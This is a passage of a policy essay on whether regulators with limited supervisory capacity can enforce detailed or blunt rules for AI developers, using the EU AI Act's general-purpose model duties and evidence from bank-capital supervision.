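# Supervisory capacity and the choice between detailed and blunt AI regulation

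## What a regulator must do to enforce a detailed or a blunt rule

A government that regulates companies which develop and sell artificial intelligence can give them detailed duties, which only experts can check, or blunt ones, which a clerk can check against a number. Which kind it can enforce depends largely on its regulator's supervisory capacity, meaning the skilled staff, time, access, money and independence the regulator has to check compliance and act on what it finds.

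A developer about to train a large model might face two rules. The first requires it to assess serious risks, reduce them adequately and report how. The second requires it to notify the regulator if training exceeds a stated amount of compute, the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The duty to reduce risk is a detailed rule, because only experts who examine evidence can judge whether the developer has fulfilled it. The duty to notify is a blunt rule, because the regulator can check it against one measurable quantity with little judgement. "Detailed" describes the checking and has little to do with the length of the text, since most of the regulator's work under the first rule comes from the single word "adequately".

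### The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

Both rules exist in European Union law. The EU's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. A company that develops such a model and places it on the market is a "provider" under the Act. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, every provider must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content on an official template. Most open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties. A model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models counts as having "systemic risk". Under *Article 55*, in AI Act Documents' copy, the provider of such a model must also evaluate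 it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The provider can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires a report on each model with systemic risk, or try to persuade the Commission that some other means is adequate.

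The Commission, the EU's executive, is the sole enforcer of the duties for general-purpose models and acts through its AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems, the products that companies build with models (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

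### The five tasks of administration

To enforce either rule, a regulator has to find the companies it covers, obtain information from them, verify that information, judge whether what they did is adequate, and impose a sanction that survives a challenge. The regulator needs very different people for these tasks depending on whether the rule is detailed or blunt.

A compute rule relies mainly on developers to report that they are covered. The European Commission's text of *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes the compute threshold or after the provider learns that it will. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, providers can know this early because training takes considerable planning and compute is allocated in advance. The regulator still has to find developers that don't report. The Commission may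 designate a model that nobody has notified, but it must first become aware of the model, so it needs someone who follows the industry and can estimate from outside how much compute a company has used.

A rule that covers "dangerous" or "highly capable" models without setting a number makes this clerical task a scientific one. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so a developer may not know beforehand whether a duty defined by capability will apply to it.

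**Obtaining information.** The compute notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, and an official can use a form to check that the compute figure is included. A risk filing includes test results, descriptions of safeguards and the reasoning that connects them. Lawyers can draft a demand for more information, but only someone who has run such tests would notice that a test is missing.

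Once the regulator has sent the demand, though, it can easily establish a refusal. The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the substantive duties, failing to hand over documents or refusing access to the model. A detailed regime therefore includes blunt offences, such as failing to hand over a document, which a regulator might be able to prove even if it could never prove that a provider's risk reduction was inadequate.

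To check a compute figure, a regulator needs records of the hardware and the training run, and an engineer who can judge whether the figure is plausible. To check a risk assessment, it may have to test the model. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office do this, after consulting a board of member-state representatives, when documents are insufficient for assessing compliance or when it is investigating systemic risks.

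*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for access, lets the European Commission demand access to source code, the hosting infrastructure and the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The Commission can also have the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. The decision demanding access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, so the regulator needs an engineer even to write it. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation, but it then takes on the additional, smaller job of examining their ownership ties, their security arrangements and their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

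**Judging adequacy.** The compute notice requires almost no judgment of adequacy, since a model is either above the threshold or not. Under EU law, however, a provider may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and Commission staff must then weigh the argument. The provider bears the burden of proof, which helps a small office because the Commission rejects arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated, and the classification stands.

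Enforcing the risk duty mainly means judging whether a developer's mitigation is adequate, and Article 55 contains no formula for this. The regulator must decide which harms the model could plausibly cause, whether the developer's tests would have revealed them, and whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. This requires expertise in both machine-learning evaluation and the field of the feared harm, such as cybersecurity or biology, and few people have both.

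**Imposing and defending a sanction.** The regulator needs lawyers at this stage under either kind of rule. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The provider also gets access to the file, and the outside lawyers, economists and technical experts it names can normally read the documents without redactions. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, but the total generally cannot exceed ten years. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

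When a case concerns whether a company's measures are adequate, the company's experts can attack every technical judgement in the file, and the regulator needs people who can still defend those judgements years later. In a case about compute, the parties would argue only over a figure and a date. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the preferred tool, with formal powers in reserve. These dialogues require less legal work than formal cases but occupy the same technical staff.

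### Specific rules, company plans and blunt limits

Debates about AI law often use the word "prescriptive" for three arrangements that load these tasks quite differently.

As an example of a specific technical rule, Schuett and colleagues give a duty to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its behaviour. An inspector with modest training could confirm that a company had used the method, but deciding that every company ought to use it, and rewriting the rule when a better method comes along, takes deep expertise. A specific rule therefore requires expert work in drafting rather than checking. The regulator does that work once for all companies, but has to repeat it whenever the technology changes.

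A regulator can also review risk plans written by companies. The law states a broad aim, each developer decides how to meet it, and officials judge the resulting plan. Such a law is comparatively easy to draft, but every plan filed needs expert review.

A blunt limit is a maximum or minimum that the company must respect, such as a cap on training compute. Checking compliance is like checking whether a driver has kept to a speed limit. Choosing the number still requires a judgement about risk, and a limit can be fully enforceable even if the number is badly chosen.

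Schuett and colleagues accept that specific rules are easier to enforce and broad principles more costly, yet they recommend starting with principles and making the regime more rule-based over time. Their case depends on the assumption that regulators are better placed to assess a company's practices than to prescribe them. This is plausible while safety practices are immature, since a premature technical rule could fix a poor method in law and encourage box-ticking. But the approach requires regulators to judge whether practices are adequate, which is the task that needs the most skill, and Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise. To address this, they call for close oversight by regulators and third parties and an urgent build-up of regulatory capacity. The recommendation is much weaker for a government that cannot manage that build-up, and they allow that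 a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if their assumptions fail.

### Thresholds and limits

Most of the compute figures in today's AI laws are thresholds for determining who owes a duty, not limits that nobody may cross.

The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Developers may exceed this threshold by any amount, but they must notify the Commission and, unless they rebut the presumption, meet the duties in Article 55. The Commission's guidelines use a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, together with an ability to generate language, images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. In the United States, a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and likewise did not cap training compute.

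Schuett and colleagues describe compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. They treat compute thresholds as an initial filter to select developers for closer assessment. The European Commission has a similar purpose for its own threshold, and can update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models".

EU law uses a blunt threshold to identify developers, who then fall under its detailed rules. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of filings but make none of them easier to review. A legislature with few experts is therefore seldom choosing between a purely blunt and a purely detailed law. It has to combine them by deciding whether the threshold triggers an expert review, acts as a limit in itself, or is set aside when a company provides evidence that it should not apply.

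### What supervisory capacity consists of

Headcount is the easiest part of supervisory capacity to measure, but it is a poor indicator of the rest. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus, added a requirement that the AI Office have adequate resources. Its preamble is more specific, mentioning human, financial and technical resources, "a sufficient number of permanent personnel with in-depth competences", and work "within reasonable timeframes". The requirement does not change the EU's budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any particular sum.

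A regulator needs staff whose skills match the task. An office with twenty lawyers and no evaluation engineer can pursue a missing document but cannot judge a test. Time matters because a company may replace a model before the regulator reaches a correct finding about it. The regulator needs money for salaries, computing power and outside evaluators. It also needs independence, which means that the people who judge a company do not depend on it for income or fear pressure when they rule against it.

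A regulator's access depends on its legal powers, which can vary even within a single office. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office may now enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff when it supervises certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If it finds non-compliance, it may also recover the full cost of its supervision from the company. These inspection and cost-recovery powers do not cover the supervision of general-purpose models as such, so the office has more capacity to supervise a chatbot than the model underneath it.

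### Three terms from bank regulation

Bank supervisors have decades of experience with detailed and blunt rules side by side, mostly in capital rules. A bank's capital is roughly its shareholders' money plus its retained profits, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees on the international minimum standards.

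A risk weight is the share of an asset's value that counts when a supervisor or bank calculates required capital. Suppose the requirement is 8% of risk-weighted assets. A bank with €100 million of company loans at a weight of 100% needs €8 million of capital. If it instead holds €100 million of mortgages at a weight of 50%, only €50 million counts and it needs €4 million. When the weights come from a short official table, checking them mostly means making sure each loan is in the right row.

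The internal ratings-based approach (IRB), which the Basel Committee introduced in the Basel II accord of 2004, lets a bank estimate its own credit risk with models that its supervisor has approved. The bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default and, in the advanced version, also how much it would lose. An official formula turns these estimates into a capital requirement. If a bank halves its estimate of defaults, its required capital falls, and the supervisor has to find out whether the loans became safer or the model now understates their risk. The IRB is a fully detailed rule and the closest equivalent in banking to an AI developer's report on the risks of its own model.

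The leverage ratio divides a bank's capital by its total exposure, with no adjustment for risk. Under the Basel III minimum of 3%, a bank with €100 million of exposure needs €3 million of capital, whether it has lent the money to a stable government or a failing shipyard. Supervisors must still verify the total, including off-balance-sheet commitments, but they don't need to judge its risk. A bank that falls below 3% has broken the rule, whereas an AI developer that passes 10^25 FLOP only takes on new duties.

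## Theory: when a regulator with few staff does better with a simple rule

A bank that understates the risk of its loans can hold less capital, and an AI developer that understates the risks of its model can spend less on reducing them. In both cases the firm knows something that the regulator can learn only by investigating. Economists have modelled this problem for decades, mostly for taxes, pollution and banks, and have shown when a shortage of staff makes a detailed rule unenforceable.

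### The deterrence condition

A firm that cares only about profit reports honestly when the penalty it expects is larger than its gain from misreporting:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from misreporting

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this condition to India's data protection law with illustrative figures. A company saves 100 million rupees a year by not complying, but risks the maximum fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of 1 billion. Compliance pays if the chance that a breach both happens and leads to a sanction is above 2.9%. The maximum fine is therefore large enough in principle, and compliance depends on the regulator's capacity to detect breaches. However, the 2.9% threshold applies only if the company would pay the maximum. If the fine and the reputational loss were each a tenth as large, the threshold would be 29%.

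Regulators often have reason to seek less than the maximum penalty, particularly under detailed rules. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), if a company followed official guidance, regulators' enforcement policies often require it only to fix the problem going forward. Regulators also find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure, since no system can prevent every failure. A developer accused of inadequate risk reduction can argue that it followed guidance and that the failure was isolated, whereas one that passed a compute threshold and failed to notify the regulator has much less to say in its defence.

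Game theory gives a reason to doubt that a legislature can make up for a small staff with larger fines, if inspectors also weigh their own costs. When fines rise, fewer firms cheat, so inspections turn up less and inspectors carry out fewer of them, until cheating returns to its old level, which depends only on the inspectors' costs and rewards. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this "paradox of penalties" and the laboratory experiments on it, in which higher punishment did reduce inspection but offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts. Larger fines therefore probably help somewhat, but making inspection cheaper addresses the problem more directly.

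### How staffing enters the condition

The chance of detecting a misreport is the share of filings that the regulator reviews, multiplied by the chance that a review finds the misreport. The share reviewed is the number of reviewer days available divided by the number needed to review every filing (the number of filings times the days per review), up to 100%.

The following example is invented. An AI office has five reviewers, who each have 200 days a year to read filings. A proper review takes 100 days and catches a serious misreport six times out of ten. A developer gains €20 million by misreporting and pays €50 million if the office catches it.

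| Invented figures | Detailed rule, 10 filings | Detailed rule, 20 filings | Blunt rule, 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer days available | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days per review | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Share reviewed | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a review | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of detection | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| Expected penalty | €30m | €15m | €45m |
| Gain from misreporting | €20m | €20m | €20m |

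With ten filings, developers do better by reporting honestly. With twenty, the office can review only half of them, and the expected penalty falls to €15 million, which is less than a developer gains by misreporting, even though the law, the fine and the quality of the reviewers are the same. The expected penalty equals the gain at 15 filings. Every developer in the example has the same gain, so all of them would start to misreport at the sixteenth filing. Real developers have different gains, so misreporting would spread more gradually.

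A blunt rule, such as a duty to notify above a compute threshold, makes each review quicker and more accurate. The same office could handle 450 notices before deterrence failed. Less specialised staff could also do much of the work, so reviewer days would be easier to find. The penalty is easier to defend in court. However, the gain from breaking the rule could rise or fall. A developer that hides a training run from a notification duty avoids some obligations, but one that evades a hard cap on compute may obtain a more capable model than any rival that complies, which could be worth far more than €20 million. The 90% also applies only to notices the office receives, not to training runs it has to find itself.

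The office could instead give each of the twenty filings 50 days. If this also halved accuracy, the expected penalty would stay the same. But if the easiest half of the work caught most misreports, so that accuracy fell only to 45%, the expected penalty would be €22.5 million and honest reporting would again be more profitable. Experiments could measure how quickly accuracy falls as reviewers hurry.

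Reviewers may also condemn honest filings, which weakens deterrence. Suppose they wrongly condemn one honest filing in ten and the office reviews everything. A dishonest developer expects to pay €30 million in penalties and an honest one €5 million, so honesty saves only €25 million. If reviewers accused firms at random, honesty would not lower the expected penalty, and reviews would deter nobody. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) likewise finds that false positives and audit costs reduce the benefits of auditing. It adds that when inspection is hidden, firms respond to the chance of an audit they perceive, which may be lower than the actual chance. A small office therefore gains from announcing how much it inspects, provided the figure is reasonably high.

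Firms can also affect how hard they are to supervise. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models an AI vendor that chooses how auditable its product is, and evidence of harm is more likely to emerge if the product is auditable. A developer could similarly lengthen every review by filing a thousand pages where a hundred would do. It would have less room to do this on a form with one box for a compute figure.

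A regulator can make dishonesty less profitable by reviewing filings before the firm profits from them. In the example, the developer keeps its €20 million even when the office catches it. If it lost that gain when caught, the condition would become: chance of detection × (penalty + gain) > gain. With twenty filings, the left side is €21 million, so honesty would be slightly more profitable. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar condition and concludes that partial checking can be enough when the reviewer also rejects whatever it cannot verify. For an AI regulator, this would mean holding back models until someone had reviewed them, and an office with a backlog would come under pressure to approve them without proper review.

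### Self-reported risk and the leverage ratio

The best-known model of a blunt rule that protects a detailed one comes from bank regulation. In *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, Blum (2008) considered banks whose required capital depends on the risk they report themselves, as it does under the internal ratings-based approach. No bank would lie if supervisors could identify every dishonest bank, or punish the ones they caught severely enough. Blum studied the case where supervisors can do neither very well.

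Limited liability caps the punishment. Shareholders can lose no more than they have put into the bank, and depositors or the deposit insurer bear the rest. Shareholders in effect have an option to walk away from further losses, which is worth most when the bank has little capital. Such a bank also has little left for a supervisor to take. A bank lies so that it can operate with less capital, and having less capital makes it harder to punish.

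Suppose a bank with €100 million of loans should hold €8 million of capital but reports risks so low that it needs only €2 million. In a bad year it loses €3 million and fails. The supervisor now has good reason to think the bank lied, but the bank has no money to pay a fine. Under a 4% leverage ratio, the bank would have to hold at least €4 million whatever risks it reported. The lie would save it €4 million of capital instead of €6 million, its owners would have twice as much of their own money at stake, and after the same loss the supervisor could seize the remaining €1 million. The supervisor would not need to examine the loans. The drawback is that a bank that really is safe must also hold €4 million, when €2 million would have been enough.

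Blum's floor supplements the risk-based requirement and leads banks to report their risks more honestly, which supports combining the two kinds of rule when supervision is weak. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, later found patterns in bank data that fit Blum's model. A comparable floor for AI might be a minimum level of security for every AI model above a compute threshold, whatever risk its developer reports. Developers would then save less by reporting a low risk. Blum's argument about punishment applies less well to AI, because a large developer can pay fines that a failed bank cannot. It applies mainly to small developers and to disasters whose damage exceeds what any company owns.

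In *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, Colliard (2015) disputes that a leverage ratio is the right remedy, arguing that Blum's result depends on having only two types of bank and two levels of loss. With a full range of banks, the leverage floor binds on the safer ones, and they lend less. Interest rates on loans then rise, making extra lending more profitable, so riskier banks above the floor have more reason to understate their risks and lend more. Colliard would make required capital respond less to each bank's reported risk across the whole range, which amounts to a leverage ratio only when there are two types of bank.

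Colliard also examines penalising a bank when its losses are improbably high given what it reported, which would check reports without reviewing the models behind them. Bank regulators have done this for trading risk since 1996, by comparing banks' daily forecasts with their results. The method needs frequent outcomes, so it works poorly for loans, where forecasts typically cover a year and data are scarce. It also fails when the models differ only about losses so large that the bank would already be in default. The lack of frequent outcomes is a worse problem for an AI developer's estimate of a rare catastrophe, since many years without a catastrophe would be consistent with both an honest estimate and a badly understated one.

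Theory offers some guidance on which reports a supervisor should review when it cannot review them all. In the model in *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation* (2004), the supervisor audits banks with little capital the most. These are the banks that report low risk, and they receive more scrutiny than banks that report high risk because a bank gains nothing by exaggerating its risk. An AI office with time to review half its filings should similarly give more of its reviews to developers whose reports, if accepted, would excuse them from the most work.

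### Rules chosen because they are cheap to enforce

Economists usually prefer taxes to limits because a tax equal to the harm lets a firm continue if its activity is worth more than the damage, while a limit stops valuable and worthless activity alike. Yet governments ban Sunday liquor sales and restrict hunting to certain seasons instead of taxing these activities. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, explain that such restrictions are easier to enforce. To enforce a special tax on Sunday sales, an inspector has to find out whether the shop recorded them as Saturday's. To enforce a ban, the inspector only has to drive past, and any neighbour can report an open shop.

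In their model, an official receives some reward, such as a better career, for proving a violation. Proving a breach of either rule in court has a cost. Finding a breach of the limit is free, but finding an unpaid tax requires an investigation. If the reward covers both investigation and proof, the tax is enforceable and gives the better result. If it covers only proof, officials can enforce only the limit. If it doesn't cover proof, neither rule works. The argument for a blunt rule therefore holds only in a middle range of capacity, where the government can prove a simple violation but lacks the resources to look for a complicated one.

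Glaeser and Shleifer also assume that the activity does more harm than good when unregulated, so a ban is better than no regulation. Suppose, in invented units, that each firm causes 6 of harm, and that valuable firms gain 10 while marginal firms gain 2. If 40% of firms are valuable, the unregulated industry produces a net loss of 0.8 per firm on average, and a ban is an improvement. If 60% are valuable, it produces a net benefit of 0.8 per firm, which a ban would eliminate. Someone who thinks that unregulated frontier AI would be good on balance can therefore accept the whole argument about enforcement costs and still oppose a crude limit. A cap that stops only the largest training runs gives up less than a ban on the industry, but it is still better than no regulation only if those runs would do more harm than good.

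Glaeser and Shleifer object to the alternative of rewarding officials more generously for finding violations, because it would also encourage illegitimate cases and false convictions. They concede that firms get around crude limits. When Mexico restricted its banks from borrowing abroad, for example, the banks borrowed through elaborate swap contracts with Western firms. They don't think this justifies using a complicated tax instead, because a government too weak to stop the swap contracts might do even worse at collecting the tax.

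A training run is also harder to see than an open liquor shop, so finding breaches of a compute limit takes some effort, but compute is still much easier to observe than danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by performance relative to the state of the art, but acknowledges that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies. It gives this as part of the reason regulators more often use thresholds of computing power, revenue or spending.

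### When the government pays for a rule's content

A speed limit tells drivers in advance what the law requires, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed leaves a court to decide afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats this timing as the essential difference between a rule and a standard. The government decides what a rule requires once, before anyone acts. With a standard, people must work out what it requires when they decide how to act, and officials must work it out again whenever they judge a case. Rules therefore suit conduct that occurs often, and standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

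Kaplow's analysis gives less support to detailed technical rules for frontier AI than one might expect. Suppose such a rule takes 2,000 days of expert time to write and cuts each review from 100 days to 20. The reviews will have saved as much time as the rule took to write after 25 filings. At ten filings a year, that takes two and a half years, and by then a better safety method may have made the rule obsolete. With few developers and fast-changing technology, a government could easily spend more expert time writing rules than it saves in reviews.

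Kaplow also separates timing from simplicity, which debates about "rules" often confuse. A rule fixed in advance can be as intricate as the Basel formulas, and a standard applied afterwards can depend on a single fact. A government with few experts saves little of their time by fixing an intricate rule in advance if it still needs them to write and update it. It saves more with a simple rule, though it will make more mistakes if it relies on a number chosen quickly.

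### The case for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues give the fullest argument for leaving AI duties broad at first. Under their plan, a law would require developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Before deploying a system, developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Regulators would have investigative powers and wide discretion to correct poor practices, and some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. Independent third parties would test models and check whether companies followed their own policies. The government would eventually judge safety cases without outside help.

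The plan does include some specific rules. Schuett and colleagues think that a law can already list the categories of information developers must report, but that a precise rule on auditing training data could be ineffective or harmful because nobody yet understands all the risks a dataset can pose. They would also limit the regime to companies developing frontier systems, of which there were only a handful when they wrote. This limit affects the deterrence condition because an office that receives few filings has time to review each one at length.

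Four of their seven assumptions concern the technology and the companies. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, and that large developers can cope with legal uncertainty. All four could remain true even if the government hired no more engineers. These assumptions are good reasons to distrust a detailed technical rule written today, especially by a government without experts.

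The fifth assumption is that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, because competition pushes them to invest too little in safety. Schuett and colleagues are unsure which approach this favours, because companies might abuse the freedom that principles give them or might game specific rules. When the regulator lacks capacity, there is more reason to distrust principles. If three of the five reviewers in the invented office left, the expected penalty with only ten filings would fall to €12 million, well below the gain from misreporting. The duty would then do little to deter a developer that wanted to cut corners, however demanding it sounded.

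In their last two assumptions, Schuett and colleagues expect the regulator to have limited expertise but still to be better at judging practices than at prescribing them. They reason that regulators have or will soon have some of the necessary expertise, and can ask independent experts for the rest. Without that expertise, the office can do neither, even though assessment may still be easier than writing rules. Outside experts could supply some of the missing staff time, but someone in government would still have to judge their work.

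Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) makes a related case. It describes rules that require each firm to analyse its own hazards and plan how to control them, as food-safety law does when it makes processors identify the points where contamination could occur. The paper recommends this approach where firms differ too much for one technical rule and the government can't easily measure the result it wants. Frontier AI meets both conditions. But a government that can't measure safety has to judge the plans instead, and an inspector who can't tell a careful plan from a merely plausible one can confirm only that the firm has written a plan. Food inspectors have an easier task because they deal with familiar hazards and many similar factories.

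I think the recommendation of Schuett and colleagues still holds if the regulator is modestly short of capacity and the number of filings stays small, but not if the regulator persistently fails to hire.

Their own fallback, a regime with more rules, is meant for cases where adequate safety measures exist and policymakers can write them down. They cite American nuclear regulation, which began with concrete rules and later became more principle-based, but in-house experts developed those early rules. A government without such experts is left with limits and duties simple enough for its existing staff to check. It could still keep a broad safety duty in the law for flagrant cases and borrow experts for the one or two it pursues.

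### Errors and detection rates

The theoretical models don't show how large a blunt rule's mistakes would be. A compute threshold catches some harmless AI models and misses some dangerous ones, and the case for it depends on how many of each there are. Even in banking, with its long records, theory mostly gives the direction of the error. In *Leverage Ratio Requirement and Credit Allocation under Basel III*, Kiema and Jokivuolle (2010) show that a leverage ratio can reduce lending to safe customers and increase lending to risky ones. They expect the fall in safe lending to be small in one of the cases they consider most relevant to a 3% ratio, but they don't calculate whether society ends up better off.

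Theorists also tend to assume a detection rate rather than estimate it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes perfect enforcement. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) instead works out when a regulator with a limited number of test results can keep out non-compliant providers without excluding compliant ones, but it warns that people could use its apparent rigour to justify regulations whose main obstacle is political or institutional. A regulator can't calculate the detection rate from its own records, because they contain only the misreports it found. Researchers have to estimate it indirectly, by planting known errors for reviewers to find or by comparing the risks that firms reported with the losses they later suffered.

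## Bank supervision: self-reported risk and overloaded supervisors

Banking is a good place to compare the risks firms reported with what happened later, because borrowers repay or default within a few years. Bank supervisors also used to rely on a short rulebook that a clerk could apply, but they now rely on risk models that only specialists can check.

### The growth of rules and supervisors

In *The dog and the frisbee*, presented at a conference of central bankers in August 2012, Bank of England officials Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued that this move had been a mistake. They pointed out that the first Basel accord of 1988 was 30 pages long and had five risk weights, so a bank could calculate its capital ratio with pen and paper. Basel II had 347 pages and Basel III had 616. The number of calculations a large bank needed rose from single figures to several million.

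Staff and paperwork grew too. Fewer than 80 people supervised British financial firms in 1979, and the number then rose almost fortyfold. British banks' regulatory returns had about 150 entries in 1974 and more than 7,500 by 2012. In the United States, the main agencies had about 4,500 staff in 1935, or one for every three banks, and about 18,500 in 2012, or three for every bank. These American ratios exaggerate the growth in supervision, because staff only quadrupled while the number of banks fell by more than half.

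Haldane and Madouros think adding rules and supervisors is self-defeating. Crises can be twenty or thirty years apart, so supervisors are slow to learn the signs of one, and hiring many new people lowers their average experience. Longer reports make it harder to see what matters. Supervisors who have to check many small rules may also act defensively, as doctors do when they fear a lawsuit, and check every rule to protect themselves while overlooking the risk that could make the bank fail. Haldane and Madouros therefore recommend fewer supervisors, perhaps far fewer, with much more experience and a shorter rulebook.

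The figures show that rules and staff both grew before a crisis that no regulator predicted. They don't show that the extra staff made supervision worse, because Haldane and Madouros don't compare well-staffed supervisors with thinly staffed ones. Haldane objected to how people used the speech. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial writers had concluded that no more examiners were needed, but Rehm reports in *U.K.'s Haldane* that a month later Haldane said he wanted a balance between rules, examiners and market pressure.

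The advice is also hard for a new AI office to follow. It could adopt a short rulebook immediately, but it couldn't hire people who had supervised AI developers through several crises, because nobody has done that.

Haldane and Madouros also tested which measure of capital best identified the banks that would get into trouble. They took about 100 of the world's largest banks, of which 37 failed or needed government help in the crisis. These 37 had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the rest, while their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different. Jackson (2024), in *Regulation Fallacies and misconceptions*, objects that major banks' internal credit models did not come into force under Basel II until 2008. Most of the pre-crisis ratios in the test must therefore have relied on the old, broad risk weights for loans. The test is evidence against those weights,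 but it provides little evidence about what banks do when they can estimate their own credit risk.

### What changed when banks used their own models

Mariathasan and Merrouche studied that question using data on 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010. Supervisors approved all the banks for the internal ratings-based approach (IRB) between 2007 and 2010. They compared each bank's ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets before and after approval, allowing for the bank's size, economic growth in its home country and changes that affected all banks in a given year.

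After approval the ratio fell by 0.029, from an average of 0.515. For a bank with €100 million of assets, risk-weighted assets would fall from €51.5 million to €48.6 million. Mariathasan and Merrouche calculate that the average bank's capital ratio would rise by 0.64 percentage points, from 10.57% to 11.21%, without the bank raising any capital. Much of the debate over Basel III concerned an increase of about two percentage points, so this gain is nearly a third as large.

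The fall does not by itself show that banks misreported. Mariathasan and Merrouche consider four explanations:

- Banks moved their money into safer assets.
- The new models measured risk more accurately than the old categories, which had, for example, given every consumer loan a weight of 100%.
- The models were wrong, but honestly so.
- Banks chose assumptions that reduced their required capital.

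To test whether banks had moved into safer assets, the researchers controlled for company loans, home loans and liquid assets. Few banks publish this breakdown, so the sample shrank to 148 annual observations. The average fall in reported risk was no longer statistically significant, though it became significant again when the researchers removed the controls for each year. Banks with little capital still reported significantly less risk after approval, even with the loan categories included. The evidence against a move to safer assets is therefore weak for the average bank but stronger for banks with little capital.

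If the old requirements had been too strict, banks could have reported less risk without becoming more fragile. Mariathasan and Merrouche looked at banks that went bankrupt or that governments rescued, nationalised or forced into mergers between 2007 and 2010. Reported risk rose before the failure among banks that had not yet adopted the IRB, as one would expect. It did not rise among banks that had adopted the IRB, and it fell among those that were weakly capitalised.

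A bank that makes honest modelling mistakes should also lend to bad borrowers and end up with more impaired loans, meaning loans it no longer expects to recover in full. Weakly capitalised banks did not have more impaired loans after approval, and may have had fewer. They also increased their dividends relative to their assets, which a cautious bank with little capital would be unlikely to do. However, the researchers acknowledge that weak banks may be slow to admit that a loan has gone bad, in which case the impaired-loan figures are little evidence of how good their models are.

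Supervision provides another way to separate honest mistakes from deliberate ones. Closer supervision should reduce deliberate misreporting, but would probably do less about a flaw that the bank itself had not noticed. Mariathasan and Merrouche describe three measures of supervisory scrutiny:

- **External audit.** A World Bank survey provides seven yes-or-no questions, including whether auditors must report a bank's misconduct to supervisors and whether supervisors can take legal action against auditors. Reported risk fell less in countries with stronger audit rules.
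- **Number of IRB banks.** Conversations with regulators suggested that supervisors struggle more when they oversee many complex banks. Reported risk fell more in countries with more IRB banks.
- **Supervisors per bank.** This also comes from the World Bank survey and is the closest of the three to a measure of staffing. The researchers discuss no separate result for it, and say only that all their estimates are consistent with deliberate misreporting.

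The missing result matters because the number of IRB banks is a poor measure of supervisors' workload. A country with many such banks may also employ many supervisors. A lenient supervisor would tend to approve more IRB banks and let them report lower risks, producing the same pattern without overwork. The audit result is easier to interpret, and suggests that people outside the regulator can do some of its work if the law requires them to report what they find.

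This evidence is all indirect, because nobody observed a bank choosing a model to hold less capital. Mariathasan and Merrouche conclude that deliberate misreporting is the only one of the four explanations that fits all their results, although the others may have contributed. There is fairly strong evidence that weakly capitalised banks understated their risks, as Blum's model predicts, but only suggestive evidence that overloaded supervisors let them.

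### Germany's staggered approvals

A German bank that chose the IRB eventually had to move all its loan portfolios to it, but a supervisor first had to approve the model for each one. So for several years, capital requirements depended on the bank's own risk estimates for some of its loans but not for others. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this overlap and the German central bank's records of individual loans to test whether banks estimated risk differently when the estimate affected their capital requirements.

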